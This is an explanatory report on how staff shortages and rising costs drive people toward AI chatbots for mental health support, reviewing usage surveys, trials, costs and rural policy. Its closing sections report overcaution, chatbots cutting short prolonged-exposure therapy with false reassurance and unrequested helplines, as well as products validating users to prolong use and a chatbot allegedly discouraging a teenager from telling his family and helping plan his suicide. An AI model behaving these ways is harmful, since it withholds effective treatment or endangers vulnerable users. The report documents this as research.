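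Changes in the count are even less informative, because much of the movement must come from how officials draw up and update the list. The count was 169 million in December 2023, according to HRSA's *Behavioral Health Workforce Brief 2023* (2023), then about 122 million in 2024 and 137 million a year later. The drop can't mean that 47 million people gained access to a psychiatrist in a single year, and the latest rise is weak evidence that shortages have worsened, though Becker's Behavioral Health reads it that way. In 2026 HRSA also kept areas on the list that its own review had proposed to withdraw, to give states more time to check them.

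The projections for 2038 vary with what counts as demand. If Americans keep using services as they do now, the country will have 2,940 more psychiatric nurse practitioners than it needs. If need rises and access improves, it will have 20,790 too few. Better pay could also draw more people into these professions and narrow the gaps.

About 29.5 million American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, but only 6.1 million of them felt they needed it. Among adults who reported an unmet need, 65 per cent gave cost as a main reason. Much of the American treatment gap is therefore a problem of price, and some of these people would go without treatment even if every therapist had free hours.

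England's total of 1.4 million covers much more than therapy, including waits for autism and dementia assessments, gender identity services and addiction treatment. Adults in community mental health services count as waiting until their second contact, according to a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services*, so some have already been seen once. These broad definitions less easily explain the longest waits, which include 75,739 children who had been waiting more than two years.

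For anxiety and depression, the NHS aims to start treatment within six weeks for 75 per cent of patients and within 18 weeks for 95 per cent. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026) explains that this is measured only among people who finish treatment, so anyone who gave up while waiting is not counted. Centre for Mental Health's *What the new mental health, learning disability and autism dashboard tells us* (2026) points out that most other mental health services have no robust, mandatory standard for access. Without one, it is hard to say what the NHS is offering the public or when it has failed to provide it.

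UNESCO's figure of 44 million teachers is by far the largest of those that count workers, and it has the least to do with cost disease. It includes replacements for teachers who leave, as Sparks (2025) reported in Education Week, and many of the new posts don't exist yet because no government has funded them. UNESCO estimates that salaries for the new posts would cost $120 billion a year by 2030. Sub-Saharan Africa alone needs 15 million more teachers, according to UNESCO. Fast-growing numbers of children and low tax revenue explain that gap better than high productivity in other industries. The global gap has also narrowed. In 2016, UNESCO's statisticians projected a need for 69 million teachers, as Childress notes in *Transforming the teaching career to better address global teacher shortages*.

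The care figures for Japan and Germany come mainly from the ageing of their populations. In Japan, fixed fees also lead to vacancies as need grows. The government sets long-term care prices nationally, so care homes can't raise their prices to fund higher wages, and care employers have recently had about four openings for every applicant. In England, the vacancy rate in adult social care fell from over 10 per cent in 2021/22 to 7 per cent in 2024/25, largely because employers recruited abroad. In the United States, 17 states had moderate or catastrophic shortages of social workers for mobile crisis teams in 2026, according to NRI's *crisis services workforce shortages and initiatives 2026 update* (2026).

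### The "cost disease socialism" account

Teles and colleagues blame shortages and rising costs mainly on government policy. They use the term "cost disease socialism" for governments subsidising demand for a service while regulations restrict its supply. Suppose a city has 100 nursery places at $1,000 a month, and licensing rules prevent anyone from opening more. If the government gives each family $300 a month, families bid the price up to as much as $1,300. The city still has 100 places, and parents soon ask for a larger subsidy. If the government also caps the price at $1,000, the extra demand becomes a waiting list instead.

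The three accept Baumol's reasoning about wages but deny that stagnation is inevitable, calling cost disease "just another term for highly differential rates of productivity growth". Recordings let the London Symphony Orchestra reach millions of listeners a month, and the three imagine an AI tutor doing the same for schools for the price of its electricity. They also think subsidies and rules protect old ways of working from cheaper rivals, and they would remove the restrictions before spending more.

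Dean Baker, in a reply also titled *Cost Disease Socialism*, agrees with most of their proposals but not their diagnosis. He argues that powerful interest groups, not socialists, restricted the supply of doctors, and that countries with more public provision spend less on health. He exaggerates in saying that Britain spends less than half the American share of GDP, since OECD figures are about 11 and 17 per cent. But the gap is large, and it counts against the idea that public funding by itself makes spending grow out of control.

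But low spending can hide a shortage. A government that pays for nearly everything can refuse to raise its budget in line with wages, as in the example of the shrinking hours. Teles and colleagues praise Canada, where federal health transfers rise with national income and hospitals work within capped budgets. This has controlled spending, but Canadian patients wait longer for specialists than patients in most other rich countries.

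Pay and turnover help tell the two accounts apart. If entry limits are the main cause of a shortage, people in the profession should earn well and stay, while qualified applicants are turned away. American doctors fit this description. They earn more than twice as much as doctors in other wealthy countries, by Baker's estimate, and medical schools reject most applicants. Care aides don't fit it, since they need little training and earn low wages. Teachers don't fit it either. The share of primary teachers worldwide who quit each year rose from 4.6 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2022, and many blamed low pay, stress and workload, according to The National's *More than 40 million extra teachers needed worldwide by 2030, Unesco warns* (2025). Tight budgets and low fees better explain the shortages in these jobs.

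Psychotherapy shows signs of both. Long training and state licences restrict entry, while the fees insurers pay drive therapists out of the networks that most patients depend on. In England, the NHS expanded its free children's services and the queue still lengthened, which supports the demand half of the Niskanen account.

Rising costs therefore lead to shortages only under some conditions. When wages outgrow a fixed budget or fee, the money buys fewer hours of work, but a government can prevent this by raising the budget in line with wages. The waiting lists and vacancy counts don't separate this effect from growing need, restricted entry to the profession or poor pay, so they don't measure how much of any shortage is due to cost disease.

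## How do shortages create demand for AI?

Someone who can't get a counsellor can wait, pay for private help, talk to a friend or go without. They can also use a chatbot, which costs little or nothing and answers at once. Hospital managers with unfilled posts and ministers who can't afford enough nurses can compare AI with their other options in a similar way.

Cost disease can also create demand for AI without a shortage, because high prices can push people towards AI even where every therapist has free hours. The participant who told Vecchione and colleagues that $200 for therapy was too much, for example, was not in a queue.

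### How many people use chatbots for support

The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. Sixteen per cent had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, as had 28 per cent of those under 30. Much of this use was closer to looking something up than to counselling. Eleven per cent of adults had looked up symptoms or a condition, and 9 per cent had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion.

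McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Nineteen per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13 per cent in a similar survey a year earlier. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody about it. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports on 2,020 of the university's students. A quarter had used AI for support in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low wellbeing.

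Estimates vary with the question and the sample. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists surveys of general adult samples with rates of use from 24 to 47 per cent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites much lower figures for narrower measures: about 8 per cent of British adults use AI for emotional purposes in a given week, and 2.9 per cent of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Most of this use involves products not built for counselling. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a British poll in which 66 per cent of users had turned to general-purpose chatbots and 29 per cent to specialised ones.

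*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. According to the article, they had seen a 49 per cent rise in the number of patients using AI for support over twelve months. Few therapists keep such a count, so the figure could instead be the share of therapists who noticed a rise. Seven in ten respondents were somewhat or very concerned about the practice, and 80 per cent worried that clients were relying on AI too much. Their patients had all found a human professional, so the survey can't show how many people use chatbots because they have no therapist.

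### The reasons people give

Several surveys asked users why they had turned to AI. West Health, an American non-profit, asked people who had recently used it for health questions of any kind. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. In Britain, STV News' *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health* reports the reasons given in Mental Health UK's poll, and Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) covers people who chose a chatbot instead of formal support such as a doctor or talking therapy.

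| Survey | Could not afford or get human help | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, health users | 19% could not afford a provider; 18% had no provider or appointment | 65% wanted a quick answer; 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately |
| West Health, health users | 14% were unable to pay; 16% could not reach a provider | 27% did not want to pay; 18% were too embarrassed |
| Varadarajan and colleagues, emotional support | 31% could not afford help; 29% could not get it soon enough | 62% did not want to burden or worry someone |
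| STV News, mental health users | Almost 25% cited long NHS waits | About 40% cited ease of access |
| Mind, users who chose AI over formal support | 18% could not get formal support | 31% preferred AI |

In every survey, some users mention problems with cost or access, but they are usually a minority. In Mind's figures, 60 of every 100 people who used a chatbot for their mental health used it instead of formal support. A rough estimate from those figures is that about 19 of the 100 did so because they preferred AI, and about 11 because they could not get formal support.

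The answers "quick" and "easy" are harder to interpret. A person might want to talk at three in the morning, when most clinics wouldn't be available even if they were fully staffed. But a person facing a ten-month wait might also tick "quick answer", so shortage may matter more than the direct questions suggest.

More therapists would not remove people's other reasons for turning to AI. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 49 per cent said their main reason was social, such as fear of burdening someone or being judged, while only 19 per cent named a practical barrier to care. Seventy-one per cent were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them worried that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's, if she went into hospital. The survey recruited participants from a website that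 pays people to take part in studies, so it may overstate how many users already have care.

Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 participants for six months through interviews, diaries and focus groups. Most were not looking for emotional support when they started using a chatbot. They used it to draft emails or plan their work, then began asking about relationships and worries, often without noticing the change. For most, the chatbot filled gaps between other support, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a problem seemed too small to bother a friend with.

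Many kept using it despite worrying about dependence and privacy. The paper calls this a constrained choice, because the alternatives are more expensive or more embarrassing, while the products encourage long use by validating users and always being ready to reply. This is a good reason not to treat heavy use as proof of satisfaction. One participant wished for a person to talk to and said they had no one. But someone who began confiding in a chatbot after asking it for help with an email was not turning to it because of a waiting list, at least at first. All 18 participants were already regular users, so the study can't show whether people with equally poor access to care mostly do the same.

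### Is use higher where help is scarcer?

If shortages drive chatbot use, people with worse access to care should use chatbots more. The best evidence that they do comes from the KFF poll, in which 30 per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults. There was no such gap in the use of AI for physical health, so the uninsured are not simply keener on the technology. Age complicates the comparison, though, because young adults are less likely to have insurance and more likely to ask AI about their mental health.

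The geographic evidence is weaker. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference in AI use between young people in metropolitan areas and those elsewhere, although rural areas generally have fewer therapists. Only 133 respondents lived outside metropolitan areas, so the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of use in metropolitan areas could have been anywhere from about half to twice the odds elsewhere.

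Among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, 28 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17 per cent of those who had not. The most likely explanation is that people with more problems seek more help of every kind.

Comparisons between countries don't settle whether shortages create demand for AI either. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* links use in Britain, Australia, China and several African countries to waiting lists, cost or scarce staff, but the surveys it draws on recruited people in such different ways that their rates of use can't be ranked. In *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy argues that too many young people use AI because they can't get the support they need, and it asks the government to fund more therapy. The association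 has an interest in this explanation because its members would provide that therapy.

A better test would offer prompt, free therapy to some people on a waiting list and compare their chatbot use with that of people still waiting. On the present evidence, poor access explains some of the demand from users, but probably less than half. Even in a country with plenty of therapists, many people would still talk to chatbots out of convenience, privacy and habit.

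### What an hour of conversation costs

Chatbots appeal to organisations that pay staff because each extra hour of counselling adds an hour of a counsellor's wages, while each extra hour with a chatbot adds mainly computing costs. Suppose a chatbot writes 40 replies in an hour and processes an average of 5,000 words of conversation before each one. At $3 per million words, processing those 200,000 words costs 60 cents.

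Mehmet Oz heads the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees America's main public health insurance programmes. In April 2025 he made a similar comparison to his staff, saying that a diabetes consultation would cost $100 an hour with a doctor and about $2 with an AI avatar, a program with a human-like face. The Association of Health Care Journalists noted that the origin of these figures was unclear.

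Such comparisons leave out the cost of building the system, testing it, supervising it and paying for its mistakes. If those costs come to $10 million a year, they add $1,000 to the cost of each conversation at 10,000 conversations a year, but $1 at 10 million. AI is therefore cheap only at a large scale, which gives sellers a reason to expand quickly.

The saving also depends on whether an organisation buys or sells care. An insurer that pays $100 for a session saves most of that if a member uses a chatbot instead, while a therapist who charges by the session loses the fee. A clinic with a fixed budget can use the money to see more patients. Demand for substitution should therefore be strongest among organisations that buy hours of care. Insurers don't yet seem to be acting on this consistently. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, many mental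 health apps are available only to patients who pay for them privately.

### Investors and the promised savings

Some investors use Baumol's argument by name. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Vijay Pande, then a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Solving Baumol's Cost Disease, in Healthcare* (2020) that the way out is "to turn services into goods". Handmade shoes are expensive, so most people accept a limited choice of factory-made ones. Most people likewise hear string quartets on recordings. Pande wrote that AI could also turn medical services into goods, because doctors and billing staff already record their decisions, and software can learn from those records at little extra cost.

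Pande's firm invests in health technology, so he was also describing a market he hoped would grow. His most concrete example was automating perhaps 5 per cent of the work of analysing medical bills and claims, which is very different work from talking with patients. He acknowledged that two of his own partners doubted that AI would save much in business software, because people still have to clean the data and handle unusual cases. He gave no measured savings. The comparison with recordings is also limited, because recordings made music cheap without making live quartets cheaper to stage.

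There is little evidence that AI saves money in mental health care. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls the savings "largely theoretical". Few health systems have checked whether AI reduces emergency visits, hospital stays or the number of patients who abandon therapy. New costs, such as staff training and connecting the software to patient records, may cancel out early gains.

The best supporting evidence comes from older digital tools. The same publication cites a 2022 review that found guided online programmes for depression and anxiety, mostly without AI, to be cost-effective. This means they produced enough health for the money, not that they necessarily lowered total spending. A £50 programme that helps people who would otherwise have received nothing may be excellent value and still add £50 per person to spending. NHS analyses estimate that digital therapies could save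 thousands of clinician hours per thousand patients, but these figures are projections rather than measured savings.

Software that writes up clinical notes has been tested more closely. Clinicians report less mental strain and burnout, but it is unclear whether they see more patients. Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist who contributed to the same publication, sees evidence that video and telephone therapy can match the quality of in-person care, but no convincing evidence that they make care cheaper. But both still take an hour of the therapist's time, so we can learn little from them about how much replacing therapists entirely would save.

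### Rural health care in the United States

Governments turn to AI when they have promised a service that their staff can't deliver. At a February 2026 event in Washington on addiction and mental health, Oz said AI avatars were the best way to help some rural communities, "whether you want it or not". NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026) reports that he expected AI to multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold without burning them out. The plans include avatars that conduct basic medical interviews. Oz suggested that robots could do ultrasound scans on pregnant women and report whether the child was healthy, without a doctor looking at the image. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care", according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare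 Solution*.

CMS later told NPR that Oz meant tools to extend the reach of licensed clinicians, not replace them. His fivefold figure is hard to reconcile with this aim. Matt Faustman, whose company sells administrative AI to clinics, estimates that paperwork can take 30 to 40 per cent of a clinician's time. Removing all of it would give clinicians 43 to 67 per cent more time for patients. To reach five times as many patients, AI would have to do much of the talking, or each patient would have to get far less of the clinician's time.

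Health care is in short supply in parts of the rural United States. More than 190 rural hospitals, about a tenth of the total, closed between 2005 and early 2024. In Hot Springs, South Dakota, where residents drive at least an hour for advanced care, six people told KFF Health News that the biggest problem was either cost or long waits caused by short staffing.

Cost disease causes only part of the gap that AI is supposed to fill. Another part comes from Congress's decision to spend less. The money for rural AI comes from the Rural Health Transformation Program, which will give states $50 billion over five years. Congressional Republicans added the program to a 2025 law at the last minute to ease concerns that the law would hit rural areas especially hard. The same law is expected to reduce spending on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, by more than $900 billion over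 a decade, though not all of that would have gone to rural areas.

The states' plans for AI are more modest than the speeches. Many want software for notes, billing codes, referrals and insurers' approvals. Washington State discussed tools to recover money it is owed. Others want to use AI in patient care. Mississippi would use it to guide ambulance crews' decisions on treatment and where to take people, and North Dakota would use it to detect early signs of chronic disease and behavioural health conditions. Kentucky will explore chatbots that coach patients on their health, and Utah is interested in a disputed experiment in which AI handles requests for repeat prescriptions. Most of these uses would assist staff rather than replace them, and CMS has not confirmed that avatars will be part of its rural strategy.

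States may not find out whether the AI tools they fund work. KFF Health News found that many applications mention tracking only the adoption of AI, not its results. Vermont's funding offer for note-taking software requires clinics to report how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not how much time it saves. Connecticut will track how often monitoring devices give accurate alerts, and Texas will require figures on cost savings. CMS has no reporting rules specific to AI, though it is preparing a form on states' overall progress. Some states are also setting up groups to help clinics choose and monitor tools. If other states record only adoption, a product that patients use without benefiting will look like a success.

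Officials argue that rural areas can't get enough clinicians any other way, and some members of the public defended Oz's idea as better than nothing. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a small Nebraska hospital, says note-taking software has reduced burnout among its clinicians, but he doubts that AI could save enough money to keep a failing rural hospital open.

Carrie Henning-Smith, who co-directs a rural health research centre at the University of Minnesota, objects to using rural patients as "guinea pigs" and fears a two-tier system in which only richer places keep human clinicians. She adds that a nurse's salary stays in the town, while payments for software leave it. Unreliable broadband is a more basic obstacle. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told AHCJ there was no good evidence that AI could deliver effective mental health care. Rural evidence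 is especially scarce. Only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care were published between 2010 and April 2025.

Telemedicine, an earlier technical remedy, has disappointed. In HealthDay's *Telemedicine not closing the mental health gap in rural areas* (2026), Ateev Mehrotra, a health services researcher at Brown University, says that simply offering video appointments does not remove the barriers rural patients face. He would start by changing how states license physicians. A chatbot avoids the licensing problem as long as nobody treats it as a clinician, but it needs an internet connection, just as a video appointment does.

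### Tutoring in England and welfare calls in South Korea

England's National Tutoring Programme, started in 2020 in response to the pandemic, helped schools pay for human tutors until its funding ended in 2024. In January 2026 the government announced plans for AI tutoring tools that could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils, and it aims to have the tools in schools by the end of 2027. Ministers defend the plan mainly on grounds of fairness, because richer families already buy private tuition. Cost also makes software appealing. By a rough estimate, fifteen hours with a human tutor at £30 an hour would cost £450 per pupil, or about £200 million for 450,000 pupils. England could hire at least some of those tutors, so the demand for AI here comes more from a limited budget than from a shortage of people.

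More than a fifth of South Korea's population is over 65, which makes it harder to find enough staff to care for older people. Local governments there use CareCall, a system from the internet company Naver, to telephone people who live alone, many of them old, and ask about their meals, sleep and health. In 2023 Eunkyung Jo and colleagues published a study based on focus groups and interviews with 34 people, including users, the staff who monitor the calls and the system's developers. They found that CareCall reduced public health staff's workload and eased some users' loneliness, but staff still had to follow up when a call suggested that something was wrong.

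## How well and how safely does AI counsel people?

If a chatbot could counsel people as well as a therapist does, counselling would leave the stagnant sector. If it can't, people who turn to it because of a waiting list get worse service and may come to harm. Researchers have mostly looked for benefits in specialised products and for harms in general-purpose chatbots, so the good and bad results seldom concern the same software.

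### The Therabot trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) reports the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Researchers at Dartmouth College used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list.

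After eight weeks, Therabot users with depression had improved by 7.9 points on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. People with depression on the waiting list improved by 4.2 points, so more than half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. The estimated effect on depression was 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations (the gap between the groups divided by a measure of how widely scores vary), which is large for a treatment of this kind. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a human professional.

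Staff watched over the conversations. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a company in the field, reports that they stepped in 15 times because a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct medical advice that Therabot should not have given. That is about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need some 264,000 interventions every eight weeks, and paying people to make them would bring back part of the labour cost that the chatbot saves. In August 2026 Therabot was still available only inside research studies, although anyone could download other apps that call themselves AI therapists, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*

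### Better than nothing, or as good as a therapist?

A trial that compares AI with a waiting list, where people get no treatment, can show that AI is better than nothing but not that it is as good as a therapist. Suppose depression scores fall by 4 points on a waiting list, 6 with a chatbot and 9 with a therapist. Separate trials against waiting lists would show that both treatments work, even though the chatbot lowered scores by only 2 points more than the waiting list and the therapist by 5.

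Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can also make the treatment look better than it is. People who expect help in eight weeks may put off other ways of coping, and people who have just received a new app may report feeling better because they expect to.

Researchers need a much larger trial to show that two treatments are about equally good. If they would accept a chatbot up to 0.2 standard deviations worse than a therapist, and want an 80 per cent chance of a clear answer when the two are in fact equal, the usual formula gives

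people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

### Comparisons with human help

Three trials published in 2026 compared AI with something more than a waiting list. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested Kai, a platform that combines free conversation with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and other methods. CBT teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them anxious or depressed. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, instructed to act as a CBT therapist, with undergraduates who had three months' training in counselling. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and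 colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT, which ran mostly on GPT-4o.

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Main result | Safety supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, Heinz and colleagues | 210 American adults, 8 weeks | Waiting list | Depression 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations lower | Staff monitored and intervened |
| Kai, Shoshani and colleagues | 977 Israeli students, 12 weeks | Group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety 2.1 points lower than in either group | Clinicians reviewed automatic alerts |
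| GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues | 90 young adults in China, 4 weeks | Student counsellors; no treatment | Neither AI nor counsellors beat no treatment | Staff monitored every chat |
| ChatMind, Kuta and colleagues | 147 English-speaking adults, 3 weeks | ChatGPT; no treatment | Depression lower by 0.47 (ChatMind) and 0.44 (ChatGPT) standard deviations | App redirected users in crisis to helplines; ChatGPT had its built-in safeguards |

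Kai has the largest trial and the most favourable result, but more than half of its advantage on anxiety came from the other students getting worse. On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, Kai users' average fell from 7.2 to 6.3, while the average in both other groups rose from about 7.5 to nearly 8.7. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, also appears to report this trial and dates it to between April and October 2025. Israel was at war for most of that time, so Kai may have protected students from the effects of a stressful period more than it treated an existing illness.

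Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so Kai's advantage over it is weak evidence of how Kai compares with effective therapy. Group therapy did help with depression at first, but the difference between it and Kai on depression was too small to meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Kai had no detectable effect on post-traumatic stress. Most of the students had mild symptoms, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a severe disorder or already in therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* quotes the investigators as saying that Kai's role is probably "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

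Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the counsellor's skill, because they told participants in both treatment groups that they were talking to AI. This removed any benefit from knowing that a person was listening. That knowledge is part of what people value in a relational service, so the trial may understate what human counsellors offer. Even so, participants thought they had gained less from the AI than from the students posing as AI. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on any difference is about half a standard deviation either way, so the trial could have missed a real benefit from both treatments or a real gap between them.

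Limbic, a company that sells AI for mental health care, ran a study with licensed therapists instead of students. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 people had live sessions with a CBT therapist, a standard model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3) or the same model with Limbic's clinical software added. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which were which. They rated the models with Limbic's software above both the therapists and the standard models, according to Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026).

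The ratings measure how well a session followed CBT, but neither a good session nor greater engagement guarantees recovery. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-week trial of another Limbic product. People used the chatbot 2.4 times as much as others used digital workbooks, but it was only as effective as the workbooks. None of these trials compared recovery rates between people with a diagnosed disorder who were given a chatbot and those given a full course of treatment with a qualified therapist.

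### Average effects

Reviews that combine many trials find smaller effects than the Therabot trial did. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on depression and no significant effect on anxiety. An effect of that size means the average chatbot user ends up less depressed than about 66 per cent of the comparison group.

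*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found a similar effect of 0.46, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no effect. Results also varied so much between trials that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a very large benefit to a moderate worsening. Some of that variation comes from combining scripted chatbots such as Woebot, which choose from replies that people wrote in advance, with chatbots that generate their own.

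It is also unclear how long the benefits last. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials found no substantial effect three months after treatment. Kai's users were still doing better than people on the waiting list at that point, although more than a third of all participants had stopped answering the questionnaires.

Averages can also hide the people whom a chatbot doesn't help. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. The users' average depression score fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57 per cent of them as not responding. The study had no comparison group, so its results don't separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery.

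### Specialised products and general-purpose chatbots

Most people who confide in a chatbot use ChatGPT or something like it, but the larger trials tested specialised products. Only two of the trials here gave people an unmodified general-purpose chatbot, to roughly 80 participants in all, and their results conflict on whether special design helps. Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on any measure, and 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group finished all nine sessions, compared with 39 per cent of the ChatMind group. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic and sensitive to trauma, GPT-4 without those instructions, or a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group whose chatbot had the instructions than in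 the other two. Both trials are small, and either result could be a fluke.

The ChatGPT users in Kuta and colleagues' trial also followed a schedule, talking about their problems three times a week for three weeks, whereas people at home can talk to ChatGPT all night for months. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

The evidence conflicts on whether heavy use helps or harms people. Kai users who sent more messages improved more, and the loneliest students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of 981 participants in which greater voluntary use of a chatbot was associated with worse social and psychological outcomes and more dependence. Differences between the products could explain the conflict. But neither trial randomly assigned people to use the chatbot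 more, so people who were recovering may have kept writing in the Kai trial, and people who were getting lonelier may have done so in the other. A study of 3,843 adolescents supports the second possibility, since anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

### Tests with invented patients

Most safety research uses invented cases, because researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot that may fail them. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, by Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), tested four language models, one of them a frontier model, on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients repeatedly retell the traumatic event in detail until the memory frightens them less. The treatment works only if the therapist lets their distress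 rise.

The models scored 0.91 to 1.00 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient had said. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. They calmed the patient mid-exercise, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis helplines. One model completed 92 per cent of tasks in ordinary CBT exercises and 71 per cent in more severe ones. Suhas and colleagues blame the training that makes models agreeable and cautious.

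Those same replies could be right for someone alone at night with no therapist to help if the exercise goes wrong. A model that can't tell the two situations apart will fail in one of them, however its developer trains it. A panel of three language models produced the scores. In a separate test of replies to suicidal users, an AI judge agreed closely with clinicians, but that doesn't show that AI can judge exposure therapy.

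Models may recognise a problem without responding to it well. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied ruptures, the moments when the relationship between client and therapist comes under strain. For example, a client might agree with everything but clearly not mean it. The study used ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking, which are much newer than the models in the trials above. Across 21 written conversations, the models matched the researchers' labels for each rupture more often than 22 mental health experts did. But the experts rated the models' repair attempts as only moderately effective, because the models moved to solutions too early and sounded scripted.

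The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the conversations from a manual that defines each type of rupture. A reader could do well by relying on explicit wording, while the experts looked for meaning across the whole exchange. The second result has no benchmark because the experts rated the models' repairs but not one another's.

Each of those conversations had about five turns. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that danger often builds over days or weeks, as a user sleeps less, sees fewer people and becomes convinced of something false. A test of single replies would miss this if every reply looked harmless. Diel and colleagues reviewed 29 empirical studies of mental health support. Of these, 18 used invented cases or benchmark questions, and only two analysed conversations between patients and chatbots.

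### Users with suicidal thoughts

In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, AI users who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported benefits much as other users did, but they also reported more reliance on the chatbot and more behaviour by it that facilitated harm. Respondents had chosen to use AI and were recalling it afterwards, so the survey can't establish whether the chatbots made anyone worse. It does suggest that trials that exclude suicidal people will underestimate how often these problems occur.

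The more serious people's condition was, the less they wanted a chatbot to refer them to a crisis service, which is the usual remedy. A user who fears the police or a forced hospital stay may stop mentioning suicide if each mention brings up a helpline number.

Chatbots have less information than clinicians do for judging suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) explains that the strongest predictor of suicide is a previous attempt or self-harm, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. It also quotes a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide in the next couple of years. No clinician can reliably identify those few, but clinicians have a legal duty of care and procedures for acting when they are worried.

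### Deaths and delusions

In 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a fictional character on the chatbot site Character.AI. In 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died after confiding in ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents allege that it discouraged him from telling his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in another.

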